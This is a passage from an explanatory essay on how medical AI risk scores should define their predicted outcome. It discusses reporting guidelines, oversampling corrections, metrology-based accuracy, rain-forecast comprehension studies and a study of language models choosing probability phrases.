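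| Conditions | "Give details of any treatments received, and how they were handled" |
| Judge | "describe the qualifications and demographic characteristics of the outcome assessors" |
| Test data | "Describe the sources of data separately for the development and evaluation datasets" |

Authors must also give their reasons for choosing the outcome. The developers of the hospital cost score would have had to explain why they predicted spending when the programme was for sick people, and a reviewer could have objected. Under another item, authors should report what information the people assessing the outcome had. If a radiologist sees an AI system's score before deciding whether a scan shows cancer, the score may influence the decision and then appear more accurate than it is.

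The item on treatments has improved since 2015. Its explanation now mentions treatments received between the prediction and the outcome, if they could change the risk. But authors still don't have to state which risk the model then estimates. A paper could satisfy the item by stating that 37% of patients received a transplant and that the analysis stopped following them at that point. A statistician would recognise this as an attempt to estimate the risk without a transplant, but a kidney specialist might not.

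One item deals with a less obvious way to change the population. When a disease is rare, developers sometimes train a model on an artificial sample with more sick patients than the clinic has. Let c be the share of patients in the clinic who have the disease and s the share in the artificial sample. A model that fits the sample then gives each patient

odds in the sample = odds in the clinic × [s / (1 − s)] / [c / (1 − c)].

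If 10% of the clinic's patients have the disease and developers raise this to 50% in the training sample, the model's predicted odds will be nine times too high. A patient with a true risk of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, gets odds of 9 to 4, which is a risk of 69%. The 69% is correct for the artificial sample but not for the clinic's patients. Under the checklist, authors should report any such step and how they corrected the probabilities afterwards.

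A test result is also specific to the place and period of the test. Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model" and speak of evaluating models rather than validating them.

The guideline has two limits as a way of telling users what a number means. First, it covers published studies, so a hospital could buy a model described in an exemplary paper and still show its doctors only "9%". Second, its glossary defines the outcome as the event that the model predicts, and adds that machine-learning researchers often call this the target value or the label. This treats the recorded answer and the event of interest as the same thing, so a paper can define its label perfectly without mentioning that doctors want to know about something else.

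### Accuracy for the question the user has

Tal proposes a remedy for that second limit. Developers usually report how often a model's predictions match the labels. For high-stakes decisions, Tal wants them to report accuracy relative to the target as the decision-maker defines it, with a margin of uncertainty. He bases this proposal on metrology, the science of measurement.

When metrologists calibrate an ordinary clock against an atomic clock, they include the atomic clock's estimated error, and their uncertainty about that error, in the ordinary clock's accuracy. In medical AI, the labels serve as the reference, as the atomic clock does. Tal proposes that any difference between the labels and the target should count against the model's reported accuracy, even if every label is correct.

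He suggests that developers ask what the labels in the data reflect, what they should reflect, and how that differs from what users want to know. For a skin cancer detector, the labels might be biopsy results, which are meant to reflect whether a patient has cancer. But Black patients in the United States are typically diagnosed at a later stage, so the data may include few of their early cancers. Doctors want to know what a timely and equally reliable diagnosis would find. A model could match every biopsy result and still be inaccurate by that standard.

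The statin example from earlier shows what such a report might look like. Let r be the risk in the records, m the share of people who start a statin straight away, and k the proportion by which statins lower the risk. If u is the risk without a statin, then r = u(1 − mk), so

u = r / (1 − mk).

In that example, r was 9.35% and m was 60%. Clinical trials suggest that k, the effect of statins, is about 25%, which gives an untreated risk of 11%. The 2018 study of patient records put k nearer 10%, which would give 9.9%. In a conventional report, the score would count as perfectly calibrated, since 9.35% of these people had a heart attack or stroke. In Tal's version, the score would be reported as between 0.6 and 1.7 percentage points too low as an estimate of untreated risk. With a treatment threshold of 10%, the doctor would learn that the patient's untreated risk is probably, but not certainly,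 above the threshold.

Such corrections would also let people compare models from different places. Suppose a second region has the same kind of patients, but only 20% of them start a statin. With k at 25%, the recorded risk would be 10.45% there, compared with 9.35% in the first region. Correcting for statin use gives 11% in both regions. Atomic clocks in different laboratories likewise agree only after each laboratory has corrected for its own conditions.

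The margin of uncertainty is hard to determine. Physicists can change the density of the caesium atoms in a clock and work out what would happen at zero density, but hospitals can't withhold treatment from patients to see how the death rate changes. They have to estimate the margin from trials and assumptions, and it will be too narrow if they have missed an important source of error. Tal acknowledges that methods for reporting this kind of accuracy in machine learning "are still in their infancy". He also accepts that matching labels is still a useful check during development and may be good enough for low-stakes uses such as shopping recommendations.

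People may also disagree about the target. Tal points out that patients, doctors, administrators and insurers could each define the same variable differently, and he recommends consulting them all. An insurer might want to know what will happen under usual care, while the patient's doctor might want to know the risk without treatment. A developer can report a separate accuracy figure for each, since no single figure would serve both.

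### Which wordings people understand

A complete definition is of little use if readers don't understand it, and the best evidence again comes from rain forecasts. In 1980, Murphy and colleagues found that people misunderstood the event the forecast's probability referred to, and recommended that the National Weather Service educate the public about it, as Gigerenzer and colleagues recount. Later researchers tried changing the forecast instead.

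The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) describes three experiments by Susan Joslyn and colleagues with more than 450 college students. In the first, students saw a chance of rain with an icon and were asked how much of the time it would rain and over how much of the region. The right answer to both questions was "can't tell from this forecast", and 43% of students answered both correctly. Those who got it wrong were more likely to say they would wear a hooded jacket or carry an umbrella, which suggests they thought rain was certain.

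In the third experiment, one group saw the usual forecast, another saw a pie chart with it, and a third also saw the chance that it would not rain. Across all three groups, 52% answered correctly. Because that figure includes students who never saw the extra phrase, the rise from 43% to 52% does not measure the phrase's effect. Comparing the groups within the third experiment gives better evidence. Students who saw the chance of no rain had significantly lower odds of making a mistake. *Not as gloomy as we thought* puts the share of correct answers in that group at about 64%, but the group had only 33 people, so the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way.

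Joslyn suggests that people find it hard to keep several possible outcomes in mind, so they settle on one to make the decision easier. A reminder that it might stay dry makes it harder to settle on one outcome. Gigerenzer and colleagues gave a different explanation, that forecasts leave out the reference class. Joslyn's explanation suggests a simpler remedy, which is to write "30% chance of rain, 70% chance of no rain". This adds only a few words and doesn't require a definition.

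*How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation* (Juanchich and Sirota, 2016) tested the other explanation in two studies with 1,337 people in the UK and the US. Stating the reference class improved people's interpretations only when the forecast also specified the area. Replacing percentages with words didn't help. The first result is a reason to state the parts of a target together, since a reader who knows which days to count still needs to know where the rain must fall.

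The wording of the reference class also matters. In *Not as gloomy as we thought*, 92 Americans rated different explanations of a rain forecast. They rated the correct one, "It will rain in 30% of the days like tomorrow", lowest for clarity, usefulness and correctness. About a third called it absolutely incomprehensible, and more than four in ten found it not at all easy to imagine. The wrong explanations, such as rain for 30% of the time, were easier to imagine, and people tended to judge an explanation more correct the easier they found it to understand.

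The newer wording, about an "ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts", did better but confused some people in a new way. When 121 people were asked what they would count to arrive at the percentage, 60% chose computer simulations, as intended, and 29% chose forecasters. People did best when asked what the forecast implied, a question that avoided reference classes, with 73% picking the statement that it was not certain to rain at all.

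These results suggest explaining an AI number in terms of familiar cases that people can picture, such as "100 people who get this score", rather than with a phrase like "patients with similar covariates". They also suggest stating the opposite outcome, as in "About 9 will have a heart attack or stroke, and about 91 will not." Both suggestions extrapolate from forecasts of rain, a familiar event, to risk scores, which most people have never seen defined.

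### Should a language model write the explanation?

Developers could ask a language model to turn a prediction into plain words for each user. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested nine models on part of this job. Each model received 100 simulated estimates of a probability, as an AI system might produce for a flood or a cancer diagnosis. It then chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The second choice depends on how closely the estimates agree. In two cases, the most likely value was 55%. About two-thirds of the estimates lay between 53 and 57% in the first case, but they ranged from 48 to 62% in the second, which calls for a less certain phrase.

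The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same numbers again. But stronger phrases didn't reliably go with higher numbers, especially for certainty, and the subject of the prediction could affect the choice. Giving the models the two key figures directly, so that they had nothing to work out, reduced the effect of the subject but didn't fix the mismatch between phrases and numbers.

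Seven of the nine models were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the strongest was GPT-5.4, so current models may do better. The experiment also tested phrases for the size of a probability, not descriptions of an event. Still, developers have a reason to let an ordinary program insert the number into a fixed sentence written and checked by a person.

Explanations matter even when experts choose the words. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues recall the alarm in 2015 when the International Agency for Research on Cancer placed processed meat in its highest category of carcinogens. The category reflects whether something can cause cancer, but many people thought it measured how much processed meat raises the risk.

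### Fitting the target on a screen

The sentence for the heart score is more than 50 words long, and many people would skip it. Some of it can go into the label. "Risk of a heart attack or stroke in 10 years, with usual care: 9%" gives the event, the time limit and the condition that matters most for a statin decision. The judge and the test data can go on a second page for readers who need them, such as the hospital staff who buy the software. People who repeat the number are also more likely to include a label than a separate explanation. Valentine observed that people who quote experts' probabilities rarely include the explanation.

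Makers may not know how their labels relate to the user's question, though they always know, or can find out, which labels they used. Even the developers of the five dialysis models that didn't report how they handled transplants could have checked what their analysis did. Relating the labels to the user's question can be harder. In *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2021) searched about 5,000 papers published up to the end of 2019 and found 13 with suitable methods for predicting what would happen under a treatment that a patient might or might not receive. They considered techniques for checking such predictions to be at an early stage. A maker who doesn't know the risk without treatment can state the recorded outcome and add that this risk is unknown. A doctor would like to know more, but the statement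 prevents the doctor from mistaking the risk of the recorded outcome for the risk without treatment.

Giving several numbers for one patient could also cause confusion. Van Geloven and colleagues illustrate one way to avoid this with an imaginary conversation in which a doctor gives each of the four dialysis risks only when the patient asks the question it answers. For example, the patient hears the risk without transplants after asking about the outlook on haemodialysis, and the risk under current transplant practice after asking what difference a possible transplant makes.

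The conversation is only an illustration, and real patients might still mix up the figures. But software could follow the same principle by asking what the user wants to decide before showing a number. A doctor considering a statin would then see the risk without the drug, and a patient who wanted to know what usually happens would see the 9%.
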